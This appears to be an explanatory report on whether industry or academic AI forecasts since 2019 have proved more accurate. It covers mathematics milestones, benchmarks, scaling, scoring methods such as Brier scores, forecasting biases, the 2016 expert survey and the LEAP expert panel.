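# How industry and academic AI forecasts have fared against outcomes since 2019

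## The two sectors, the forecasts and the outcomes since 2019

Researchers at AI companies and at universities have publicly predicted how capable AI would be by a given year. Two of these predictions were about mathematics in 2026. In 2023 Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that AI in 2026, used properly, would be a "trustworthy co-author in mathematical research" (quoted in AI Beat's *The 2026 prediction*, 2026). Christian Szegedy, who worked at Google and then became a founding scientist of the AI company xAI, bet the AI researcher François Chollet that AI would reach the level of a superhuman mathematician by 2026. He discussed the bet on the podcast episode *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math*.

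On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Quanta Magazine (2026) called it the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that in July Levant Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, posted an AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939. Between these two announcements, however, the best model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a test of research problems that no model had seen. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, judged that score short of what top mathematicians can do.

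On this evidence, AI has more or less met Tao's standard but has not clearly met Szegedy's. This is only weak evidence in the academic's favor, because Szegedy set a much higher bar and one pair of forecasters cannot represent two professions. People in both sectors still make claims about the next few years, including the chance that AI kills a great many people, and governments and investors have to decide whose claims to believe. If one sector has been reliably more accurate since 2019, its next forecast deserves more weight. A forecaster belongs to industry or academia according to the job they held on the day of the forecast, doctoral students count as academics, and chief executives form a separate group.

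### Language models, benchmarks and scaling

Most of the forecasts concern large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Buzzard, in *Where is mathematics going?*, a set of slides by a pure mathematician at Imperial College London, describes them as systems that answer questions by "next token prediction". A token is a word or a piece of one. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In training, a program compares those probabilities with the token that really did come next, over an enormous body of text, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) to reduce an error called the loss:

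L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

The sum runs over N tokens. The exponential of L is the model's perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Further training turns the predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

Scaling means training with more computing power, data or parameters. Loss falls along a regular curve as computing power C grows, usually written L(C) = E + aC^(−b), where E is the loss that remains however much computing power is used. Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the part of the loss above E by 10^(−b). A company can therefore train small models, fit the curve and predict the loss of a large model before paying to train it. In *Will scaling work*, a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic, the believer cites OpenAI's success in predicting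 GPT-4's performance this way. The sceptic answers that models need an enormous amount of text to reach mediocre reasoning, so more text may not help. Both can be right, because the formula predicts loss and forecasters mostly disagree about what a model with a given loss will be able to do.

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test tasks, to measure what a model can do. One that forecasters adopted early is MATH, a collection of competition problems. Benchmarks suit forecasting because they allow forecast questions with definite answers, such as whether the best score will be above 30% on a given date. Once the best models score close to the maximum, a benchmark no longer separates them, and researchers call it saturated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted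 and people checked, found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Test questions also leak into training data, which inflates scores.

The research organisation METR uses a measure closer to ordinary work. It works out how long skilled people need for a range of software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The task length at which that curve crosses 80% is the model's 80% time horizon. The 50% horizon, read off the same curve, is longer. An 80% horizon of three hours means that the model succeeds four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person three hours, however long the model itself takes.

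### From GPT-2 to the models of late 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a paragraph plausibly before becoming incoherent. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT brought the technology to the general public in November 2022, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In September 2024 it released o1, an early reasoning model (a language model trained, through rewards for correct answers, to write out long working before it replies). Developers did more over this period than make one model steadily bigger. *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* describes a single branch of a tree of possible technologies, along which developers kept adding changes of architecture, new ways of gathering data, then reasoning, then agents (models that carry out a task over many steps).

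AI has advanced far in mathematics, though unevenly. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI and formerly a professor at Princeton, recalled in OpenAI's podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?* that Google's model Minerva had astonished him about four years earlier by finding the line through some given points. His colleague Ernest Ryu remembered that early in 2025 models still could not settle the shared costs of a camping trip with 17 purchases. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model earned 35 of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, which is a gold-medal score. Bubeck now considers mathematics below research level saturated as a measure of progress.

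The next results, on research problems, were harder to interpret. Around October 2025 Bubeck announced that a GPT model had found solutions to ten Erdős problems that a public website listed as open. The solutions were already in the literature, in different mathematical language, and the model had matched them to the problems, but many readers thought it had produced new proofs. By the time of the podcast he counted more than ten new solutions, some of them from unreleased models, though this is a company's count of its own successes. Whether a forecast that "AI will solve an open Erdős problem in 2025" came true in October depends on what its author meant by "solve".

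METR's measure also rose quickly. The best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey of its forecasting panel. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the growth that the median expert had forecast for more than eight months came in under three weeks.

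The newest models date from November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. Those three companies and Meta had by then released 44 models that year, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, with a score of 65. Leading models still score well below the maximum on some tests. On AutomationBench, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%, ahead of Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's own table.

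AI use has also grown, though the figures come largely from companies that sell it. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that weekly requests to its frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026. More requests do not necessarily mean that the businesses got more done.

### Why the sectors might forecast differently

People inside an AI company have information that outsiders lack. The model that refuted the unit distance conjecture was internal to OpenAI. When the company announced its Olympiad result in 2025, it said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. People on the project already knew what outsiders still had to forecast. Companies also have the computing power to run the trial models used to plot scaling curves. This information advantage suggests a first hypothesis, that industry researchers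 should make smaller errors than academics, especially on questions that resolve within months, because private results help less with longer-range forecasts.

Two forecasts by Alexander Wei, who worked on the Olympiad model at OpenAI, are slight evidence against the idea that access to a company's data makes forecasts more accurate, since he underestimated progress both at a university and at the company that was about to make it. According to his account, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, in 2021 he was a doctoral student and forecast for his adviser Jacob Steinhardt that models would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025. He thought the other forecasters were too optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, he said that a colleague asked him in his first week at OpenAI when a model would win Olympiad gold, and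 that he thought 2025 "really unlikely". He told both stories after the success, when having been surprised makes the achievement look larger. Bubeck likewise said that the progress surprised everybody, including OpenAI's staff. Sarma and colleagues observed that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk, so access to data evidently does not settle how to interpret it.

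The advantage may also be shrinking. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal training curves and asked other companies to adopt a common measure of loss, according to Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), an Arabic news report. If those companies agree, outsiders will be able to fit some of the same curves.

The second hypothesis is that incentives distort industry's forecasts. A company that sells AI, or is raising money to build it, gains when people expect rapid progress, and its employees often own shares. University researchers have less to gain in this way. If the hypothesis is right, industry should tend to predict too much too soon, and more so in public statements than in anonymous surveys. This motive is a good reason to check a forecast, though the forecast can still be right. In his slides, Buzzard called the "hype machine" an essential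 part of the funding model. He contrasted its promise of superhuman mathematics within a few years with his observation that language models had never told mathematicians anything profound that they did not already know. He was describing the models of the time, and according to Quanta Magazine's account of the unit distance result, his description was out of date by May 2026 at the latest. *The AI Mathematician* (He, 2024) had also called Szegedy's earlier date of 2030 for computers to overtake people at proving theorems "over-optimistic", a judgement that looks less safe now than it did in 2024.

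Academics also have a stake in the outcome. Akhil Mathew, the University of Chicago mathematician who suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that the change was unsettling, especially for junior mathematicians. Someone whose profession is at risk may be slow to believe that the risk is near. No one has shown that this affects academic forecasts, but it would bias them toward slower progress, whereas owning shares in an AI company would bias forecasts toward faster progress. A gap between the sectors could come from bias in either or both.

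Movement between the sectors complicates both hypotheses. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) described mathematicians leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and start-ups such as Harmonic and Math Inc, which Szegedy has joined. Ryu was a professor at UCLA when he settled a 42-year-old question about a standard optimisation algorithm. He had worked on it for more than 40 hours without success before solving it with ChatGPT in twelve hours over three days. He now works at OpenAI. If the people who expect the most from AI are the ones who take jobs in it, industry will look more optimistic than academia even if private results and shares have no effect on anyone's judgement. Tracking individuals would show whether their forecasts change when their employer does.

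### Four kinds of prediction

Capability forecasts are about what a model will be able to do under test conditions by some date, such as win Olympiad gold. They are the easiest forecasts to check because benchmarks and contests measure the outcomes.

Predictions about returns to scaling are narrower, because they concern only what more computing power, data or parameters will achieve. On 5 December 2024 Bubeck debated Tom McCoy of Yale. According to the Simons Institute's *Debate* (2024), the motion was that current scaling methods suffice to generate the new proof techniques that major open conjectures need. Bubeck recalled on the OpenAI podcast that about 80% of the audience voted no at the start and about half at the end. He now considers the doubters plainly wrong, since models began to do research-level mathematics about eight months later. But he also said that OpenAI got there through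 a good deal of research besides scaling. By his account, then, the doubters misjudged what models would soon do, but they may still have been right that scaling alone would not do it. The two famous results of 2026 do not show that the motion was right either, because both were counterexamples, and a counterexample need not involve a new proof technique.

Deployment, the third kind, covers how widely people use AI and how it affects output and jobs. Forecasters expect it to come much later than capability. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the difference to the second question, which asks about economic adoption as well as ability. An expert could forecast one of these well and the other poorly.

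Catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or human extinction, is a fourth kind, and none of its central forecasts has resolved. If one researcher puts the probability this century at 1% and another at 10%, both expect any given year to pass without a catastrophe, so such a year does little to show who is closer. Human extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts. The remaining evidence is indirect, and its value depends on how well accuracy on one kind of question predicts accuracy on another. A forecaster who foresaw Olympiad gold in 2025 was right about what a model could do on a set of contest problems, but estimating catastrophic risk requires judging how such models will behave when they are far more capable, who will control them, and whether anyone could stop a failure in time.

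## Collecting forecasts, assigning a sector and scoring them

Comparing industry and academic forecasts involves collecting them, assigning each forecaster to a sector, judging which forecasts came true, and scoring the results. Choices at each step can favour one side, so researchers should write down the rules before they look at the outcomes.

### Choosing the forecasts

A forecast qualifies if its author made it publicly on a known date, and if it has a deadline and an outcome that an outsider can check. "A model will win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025" qualifies, but "AI will transform mathematics" does not, because it has no deadline and nothing definite to check. The State of AI Report, an annual review that has published predictions since 2018, follows a similar rule. Each prediction names an event, a threshold and a deadline about a year away, nobody edits the wording afterwards,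 and the next year's edition grades it. By 2026 the report had graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. It warns readers to be suspicious of the partials, which made up five of the ten verdicts in 2026.

Company targets and conditional scenarios each belong on their own list. A company that announces what it will build by 2028 is partly trying to motivate staff and attract investors, and its own researchers may privately put the chance of success at one in three. A conditional scenario, such as "If computing power keeps growing fourfold a year, models will do X by 2028", is a forecast only if the condition holds.

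The main reason to fix the rule early is to prevent cherry-picking. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a supermarket that sells out of strawberries by midday. The manager asks whether anyone forecast the rush, but never checks the forecasts for ordinary days. Forecasts checked only after extreme events look too low, even when they are perfectly calibrated (when events given a 30% chance, say, happen 30% of the time). Something similar happens in AI when a model wins a contest and journalists look for academics who said it couldn't, or when a product fails and they look for executives who promised it. A fair collector first picks the people and publications, then takes every qualifying forecast from them.

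Survivorship distorts the record in a similar way. People who made a bold call and were right become famous, so a list of famous forecasters contains too many who were lucky. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had arranged his answers to maximise his chance of winning, not the accuracy of each one. A collector can avoid survivorship bias by drawing names from a list that existed when the forecasts were made, such as people who published at a 2020 conference.

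Some industry statements are not really forecasts, because the speaker has already seen the result. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an automated forecasting system, addressed a related problem, since the system's web searches sometimes revealed the answer. It rescored the system twice, once without the suspect questions and once with the forecast on each of them set to 0.5. Both checks would also work for forecasts by company insiders.

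### Assigning a sector

Alexander Wei's 2021 forecast of mathematics scores counts as academic because he was a doctoral student when he made it. He later joined OpenAI, so a scorer who went by his latest job would count the forecast as industry.

Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin of the University of Rochester counted 221 professors at North American universities who took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) found a growing flow from universities to technology companies, and suggested that specialists in deep learning, the technique behind language models, have particular reasons to leave. Assigning forecasters to a sector by their current job would therefore move a large part of academia's record to industry, probably including forecasts by many of the people who knew the technology best.

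Some people work in academia and industry at the same time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers in which 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry. These figures add up to 103%, so some respondents evidently counted in both. A comparison of sectors should put them in a separate category.

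Non-profit and independent forecasters also need a separate class. They include METR, the research institute Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project, which publishes timelines and scenarios. Leaving them out can lose much of the data. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey about the prospect of conscious AI, 27 participants worked in academia, 22 in research organisations outside it, 8 in other non-profits and only 2 in industry. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) used separate classes for academics, government, industry and non-profits. It also reported that 7 of the 12 academics and 4 of the 8 people in industry it approached did not reply. Those numbers are tiny, but every survey that compares sectors should report non-response by sector, since the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

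Chief executives form the last class because forecasting is part of how they raise money. The scorer then runs the comparison with and without each extra class. If industry forecasts score better than academic ones only when METR counts as industry, the result comes from the classification.

Repeated panels are the best way to track people who change employer. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel surveys the same experts repeatedly, which, as Sarma and colleagues point out, makes it possible to follow how each person's beliefs change.

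### Deciding what happened

The forecast, or the scorer's written rule, should name the source that will settle the question and, for a benchmark, the version. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that some model will score above 50% on a benchmark of 50 problems by December. The best model solves 24, or 48%, so the forecast fails. The benchmark's maintainers then withdraw ten faulty problems, including three that the model had credit for. Its score is now 21 out of 40, or 52.5%, so the forecast succeeds even though no model has improved. The fairest rule is probably to use the version that existed when the forecaster made the forecast, and to report separately how many results the revision would change.

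Vague words, such as "solve" when applied to the Erdős problems, cause the same trouble. Two people who don't know the forecaster's sector should write down what would count as a yes before they look for evidence. They will still make mistakes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for automated resolution of questions, and note that the betting site Polymarket has repeatedly settled markets wrongly or controversially.

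Long deadlines bias early scores toward forecasters who expect fast AI progress, because a question that asks whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Suppose that in 2024 two forecasters answered 100 such questions. The first expected fast progress and said 70% every time, and the second said 30%. By the end of 2026, 20 of the 100 things have happened. On those 20 resolved questions, the first forecaster has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.49, where lower is better. If only ten more happen by 2030, the final scores across all 100 questions will be 0.37 and 0.21, and the second forecaster will have done much better.

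Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrated this by simulating 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew every probability exactly. At each check before the last deadline, the forecaster's probabilities seemed too low. Lehmann then looked at 2,018 events on the forecasting site Metaculus. Including just 35 events with deadlines later than the day he collected the data raised the frequency of yes, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. The effect could be much larger among AI forecasts, where deadlines of five or ten years are common, and it would make whichever sector expected faster progress look more accurate than it was.

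Lehmann's remedy is to score only questions whose deadline has passed. A comparison made in 2026 would then exclude a "by 2030" question, even if the event has already happened. This wastes data, so he prefers to ask forecasters for a full probability distribution over dates. If someone gives a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2028, a scorer can estimate their probability for 2026 and score every question as of the same date.

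Neither remedy helps if the long deadline changed the forecast itself. A forecaster who wants credit soon has a reason to exaggerate the chance of early events. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) found that systematic bias added about 0.011 to the Brier score on questions that could resolve at any time, compared with 0.0023 on questions with a fixed date.

### Scoring probabilities, dates and plain claims

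Let p be the stated probability of yes, and let y be 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. The two usual scores are:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The logarithmic score is 0 for a perfect forecast and falls without limit as the forecast gets worse. Someone who gave 90% to an event that did not happen gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a logarithmic score of −2.30. At 99% the scores are 0.98 and −4.61, and at 100% they are 1 and minus infinity. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected result by stating what they believe. Counting how often someone was on the right side of 50% is not proper. It is safer to report both scores, because the logarithmic score is harsher on false certainty and a single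 wrong verdict can ruin a good record.

Calibration alone is a poor measure of how useful a forecast is. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show who is more likely to win. One who gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, looks badly calibrated but gives useful information.

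The simplest measure for date forecasts is the signed error in months, which is the forecast date minus the actual date. A positive error means the event came sooner than the forecaster expected. In the 2016 survey, the median year for AI to write simple Python algorithms was 2026. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* dates the achievement to 2021, so the error is about +60 months. For sorting very long lists, the median was 2021 and Alexander gives 2022, an error of −12 months. The average signed error shows whether a forecaster's dates tend to be too early or too late, and the average size of the errors shows how far off the dates were.

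A scorer can't calculate a forecast's exact error until the event happens, but can calculate a minimum. The researchers expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, and in 2023 it still had not, so the error was already at least 36 months in the negative direction. Dropping such cases would remove the worst overestimates of progress from the record.

Many public claims have no probability at all. Someone just says that AI "will" do something. A scorer can try several values, such as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95, and see whether the conclusion changes. Applied to the 69 predictions in the State of AI Report, this gives the following average Brier scores:

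| Treatment of the 13 partials | "Will" means 0.7 | "Will" means 0.8 | "Will" means 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as misses | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Leave out | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Count as hits | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so the same record can look better or much worse than that. The high values are probably unfair, because the forecasters say they deliberately picked unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, so they can hardly have been 95% sure of each.

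The probability a scorer assigns to claims made without numbers matters less if neither sector gave numbers. When every claim gets the same probability p and a share h of them come true, the average Brier score is p² − h(2p − 1), where lower is better. The sector with the higher hit rate therefore scores better at any p above 0.5, and p affects only the size of its lead. A hit rate ten percentage points higher lowers the score by 0.04 at p = 0.7 and by 0.09 at p = 0.95. The choice of p can change which sector scores better when only one gave numbers, as when a scorer compares academics' survey answers with company researchers' remarks on podcasts.

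### Comparing with a baseline forecast

A raw Brier score depends heavily on the questions. A forecaster who knows only that a type of event happens with frequency b, and always forecasts b, scores b(1 − b) on average, which is 0.25 for coin tosses and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions of each type. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the coin tosses averages about 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the coin tosses looks better, with an average of about 0.1.

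Comparing the Brier scores of industry researchers and academics reveals little about their relative skill if the two groups answered different questions. Each group should be compared with a baseline forecast on the questions it answered. For AI benchmarks, "no change" is an easy baseline to beat because benchmark scores nearly always rise. A better baseline fits a trend to the benchmark scores published before the forecast date and uses past errors around that trend to calculate a probability. Subtracting the forecaster's Brier score from the baseline's then shows how much the forecaster's judgement added.

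Baselines can be hard to beat. In the World Cup prediction contests that MacKay entered at the University of York's mathematics department, about half of the top 15 to 20 entrants did worse than someone who gave a win, a draw and a loss equal chances. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) used another way to correct for easy questions, which works when several forecasters have answered each one. It subtracted the average score on each question and divided by the spread, so that people couldn't climb the ranking by picking easy questions.

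### How many questions the comparison needs

The best evidence comes from both sectors answering the same questions at about the same time. The scorer subtracts one sector's Brier score from the other's on each question, then averages the differences. Hard questions hurt both sides, so much of the noise cancels. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked out the statistics for comparing two language models, and they apply equally well to two groups of forecasters. The number of independent questions required is:

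n = (z₁ + z₂)² s² / d²

Here d is the gap worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, z₁ is 1.96. With 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d if it exists, z₂ is 0.84. If d is 0.02 and s is 0.15, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0225 / 0.0004, or about 440 questions. If s is 0.10, about 200 are enough. Both values of s are assumptions, and a real study would have to estimate it.

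By MacKay's rule of thumb, a score gap of 0.02 over 100 questions is convincing if the two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1. The rule requires fewer questions than the earlier result but is consistent with it, because it applies to a gap that has already been observed. If the true gap were 0.02, luck would push the observed gap below that level about half the time, so a study designed to detect it needs more questions.

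Few data sets are close to that size. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and several of those were about subjects other than AI, such as renewable energy. With 38 questions and the same assumption about s, a study could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.07 or larger.

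It is also hard to make the questions independent. If a company finds a better way to train reasoning models, scores rise on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks together, and anyone who expected fast progress does well on questions about all of them. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the estimated error 1.88 times as large on a test made of the same mathematics problems in several languages. If AI forecasting questions overlapped to that extent, the number needed would rise from 440 to nearly 1,600. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that a single lucky bet on the speed of progress cannot determine the result.

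The two groups should also be the same size. As MacKay explains, the average of several people's forecasts scores better than the individual forecasts do on average, because individual errors partly cancel. The median of 200 academics therefore has an advantage over the median of 40 industry researchers, even if the individuals are equally good. Repeatedly drawing 40 academics at random and using their median removes this advantage.

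### A worked example from 2016

The forecasts in the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues predate 2019, so they serve here only to illustrate the method. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, including folding laundry, writing a school history essay and winning at poker. For each task, they gave the number of years until they thought there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do it.

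Levermore (2023) scored the median answers. A task counted as feasible in the survey if a leading laboratory could do it with less than a year's work, so he took the forecasts for the first five and a half years and allowed one more year for the work. He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023, and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9.

He then rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%. If the 10% date had passed and the 50% date had not, the forecast counted as 10%. His table gives 24 tasks at 10%, of which 6 happened, 7 at 50%, of which 3 happened, and poker at 90%, which happened. The Brier score is therefore:

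(18 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.21

Levermore also tested whether the researchers' dates were generally too early or too late. Moving every date later by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26 (0.27 in the body of his post), and moving every date sooner by the same factor worsened it to 0.29. He worried that his rounding was unfair to the researchers, but drawing straight lines between their stated dates instead gives 0.22, so the rounding doesn't seem to have hurt their score.

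Giving every task the same 28% chance, which amounts to expecting AI to do 9 of the 32, would also have scored about 0.22. The researchers were right about how many tasks AI would do, but their views about which ones barely improved their score. Levermore was more positive about those views, because randomly reassigning the forecasts among the tasks gave a worse score of 0.31. But that was a single random draw, and the average over all possible draws is about 0.27. Random reassignment is also a weak baseline, because it attaches confident forecasts to the wrong tasks.

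MacKay describes a way to split the Brier score that explains this. Uncertainty, which no forecaster can change, contributes 0.215. The researchers lowered the score by 0.021 by distinguishing likely tasks from unlikely ones, mostly because of poker. Their poor calibration raised it by 0.018, mainly because a quarter of the tasks they gave a 10% chance happened.

Readers disputed several verdicts, and Levermore reversed two. He had ruled that AI had won at StarCraft, a strategy game, but reversed this because it had beaten nearly all human players and not the very best. He also decided, after trying it with ChatGPT, that AI could explain its moves in a computer game. The score rose from 0.19 to 0.21. Only the second reversal affected it, because the StarCraft forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

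Some readers thought ChatGPT could obviously write a good history essay, but Levermore could find no essay written entirely by AI that had earned high marks. Readers also disagreed about translation, speech transcription, and whether a model trained on huge amounts of public code had met a Python task that allowed only a few examples. Accepting the essay and translation would raise the score to 0.26, while rejecting Python and transcription would lower it to 0.16. This range of 0.10 is five times the 0.02 gap in the sample-size calculation.

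A paired comparison is less sensitive to a disputed verdict, because the same verdict applies to both sectors. If industry had said 20% and academia 10% on a disputed task, reversing the verdict would change the gap between their scores by only about 0.006, compared with a change of 0.025 in academia's own score.

Alexander graded the same survey separately, using only the median dates. He counted the essay task as achieved, and found that the researchers had been too early on six tasks and too late on six, with only Angry Birds outside their 90% range. He called the overall forecast "just right", but his tally makes it look more balanced than it was, because a task whose median date was still in the future could be counted only if AI had done it early. All six tasks that arrived sooner than expected were of this kind, with a median date of 2026. A fair check was possible on the eleven tasks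 with a median date of 2023 or earlier. By Alexander's dating, AI did only two of these by the median year, when about half would be normal, so the researchers look somewhat too optimistic on them. Levermore's scoring avoids the problem because he judged all 32 tasks at one date.

When Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022, with mostly different respondents, the results were much worse. By Alexander's count, AI could do nine of the 32 tasks earlier than forecast and none later. No task could yet have been late, because the earliest median date was 2024. But eight of the nine came so early that respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. If the probabilities had been accurate, only about three of the 32 should have come that soon. Some had even happened before the survey. For example, respondents expected AI to master poker in 2027, although a program called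 Pluribus had beaten professionals in 2019. These results make it more likely that luck played a large part in the good score from 2016.

The wording of a question also affects the score. Levermore notes that respondents to the 2016 survey gave a median answer of ten years when asked how long it would be until there was a 50% chance of an AI-written top-forty song, but a median probability of 27.5% when asked how likely one was within ten years. If one sector answered the first version and the other the second, the effect of the wording would look like a difference in judgement between the sectors.

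None of these scores separates industry from academia, because Levermore and Alexander both used the median of all respondents. Splitting the answers by sector would not have helped much, because some tasks had as few as 24 respondents. With 21% of the sample in industry, that is about five industry answers.

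## Surveys and panels that compare industry with academic respondents

Later surveys had enough respondents to report results for industry and academia separately. In 2023 Grace's team surveyed 2,778 people who had published papers at leading AI venues. The median respondent in each sector gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

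Two sectors can have the same median even when their views differ, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. Suppose that 20% of respondents in each sector answer exactly 5%. In one sector 48% give a lower answer and 32% a higher one, while in the other 32% give a lower answer and 48% a higher one. Both medians are 5%, but respondents in the second sector are more worried overall.

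Sampling probably also made the sectors look more alike. Most surveys of AI experts before 2025 drew their samples from conference proceedings, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. One example is the 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which reworded many of the 2016 questions. Company employees who publish at academic conferences do the most academic kind of industry work, and this sampling method left out engineers who train commercial models but never publish.

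### How LEAP works

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, draws on a wider range of people. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans to survey the panel about once a month for at least three years, asking five or six questions each time. The 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys were 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also puts the questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

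LEAP experts receive $2,000 for a full year's participation and can win prizes for accuracy, which the institute awards under proper scoring rules. Earlier surveys mostly did not tie payment to accuracy. The median LEAP expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. For most quantities, such as a benchmark score, respondents give a median, a value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a value they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding.

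The institute groups people by the main job they report when they enrol. If it finds someone through a much-cited university paper but they now work at an AI company, their answers count as industry. This is close to grouping people by the job they hold on the day of the forecast, though a panel that runs for three years will have to update its records as people change jobs.

LEAP's groups do not match the two sectors exactly. Of the 76 computer scientists, 41 are professors, at least eight more are doctoral students or postdocs, and some of the others work at research institutions outside universities. Of the 68 economists, 54 are professors. Pooling those who clearly hold academic posts in both groups would give at least 103 academics to compare with the 76 industry respondents. This sample would be larger than the computer scientists alone, but the comparison would mix the effect of working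 at a university with the effect of being an economist.

The industry group is also varied. Twenty of its members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 21 work at other leading or heavily funded AI companies, or contributed to a leading language model. The remaining 35 came from other lists or referrals. A hypothesis about what frontier companies know privately therefore applies to only some of the group.

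Industry people were harder to recruit than computer scientists. The institute recruited 57 participants from its industry list of 1,640 entries (about 3.5%) and 61 from its computer science list of 719 entries (about 8.5%). These counts precede the reassignment by current job, and the percentages are not exact response rates because the team invited only a random sample from some of its longest sources. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who answered the first survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. The institute counted anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk as having such ties.

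Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to under-represented groups. The weights raised the share of top-laboratory staff in the first survey from 8% to 16% and lowered the effective altruism share to 12%, but the main results barely changed. Weighting works only if the laboratory employees who answered think like those who didn't. Employees who were bound by confidentiality or too busy with the next model to respond may well have different expectations from colleagues who could spend 44 minutes on the survey.

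### What 32 differences out of 408 can show

To compare the groups, Murphy and colleagues selected 14 questions for which either a higher or a lower answer clearly means more AI progress. They left out questions such as future employment in each type of job, where it is unclear whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the figure. Many of the 14 questions covered several dates and percentiles, which gave 68 forecasts. Comparing each of the six pairs of groups on every forecast gave 408 comparisons.

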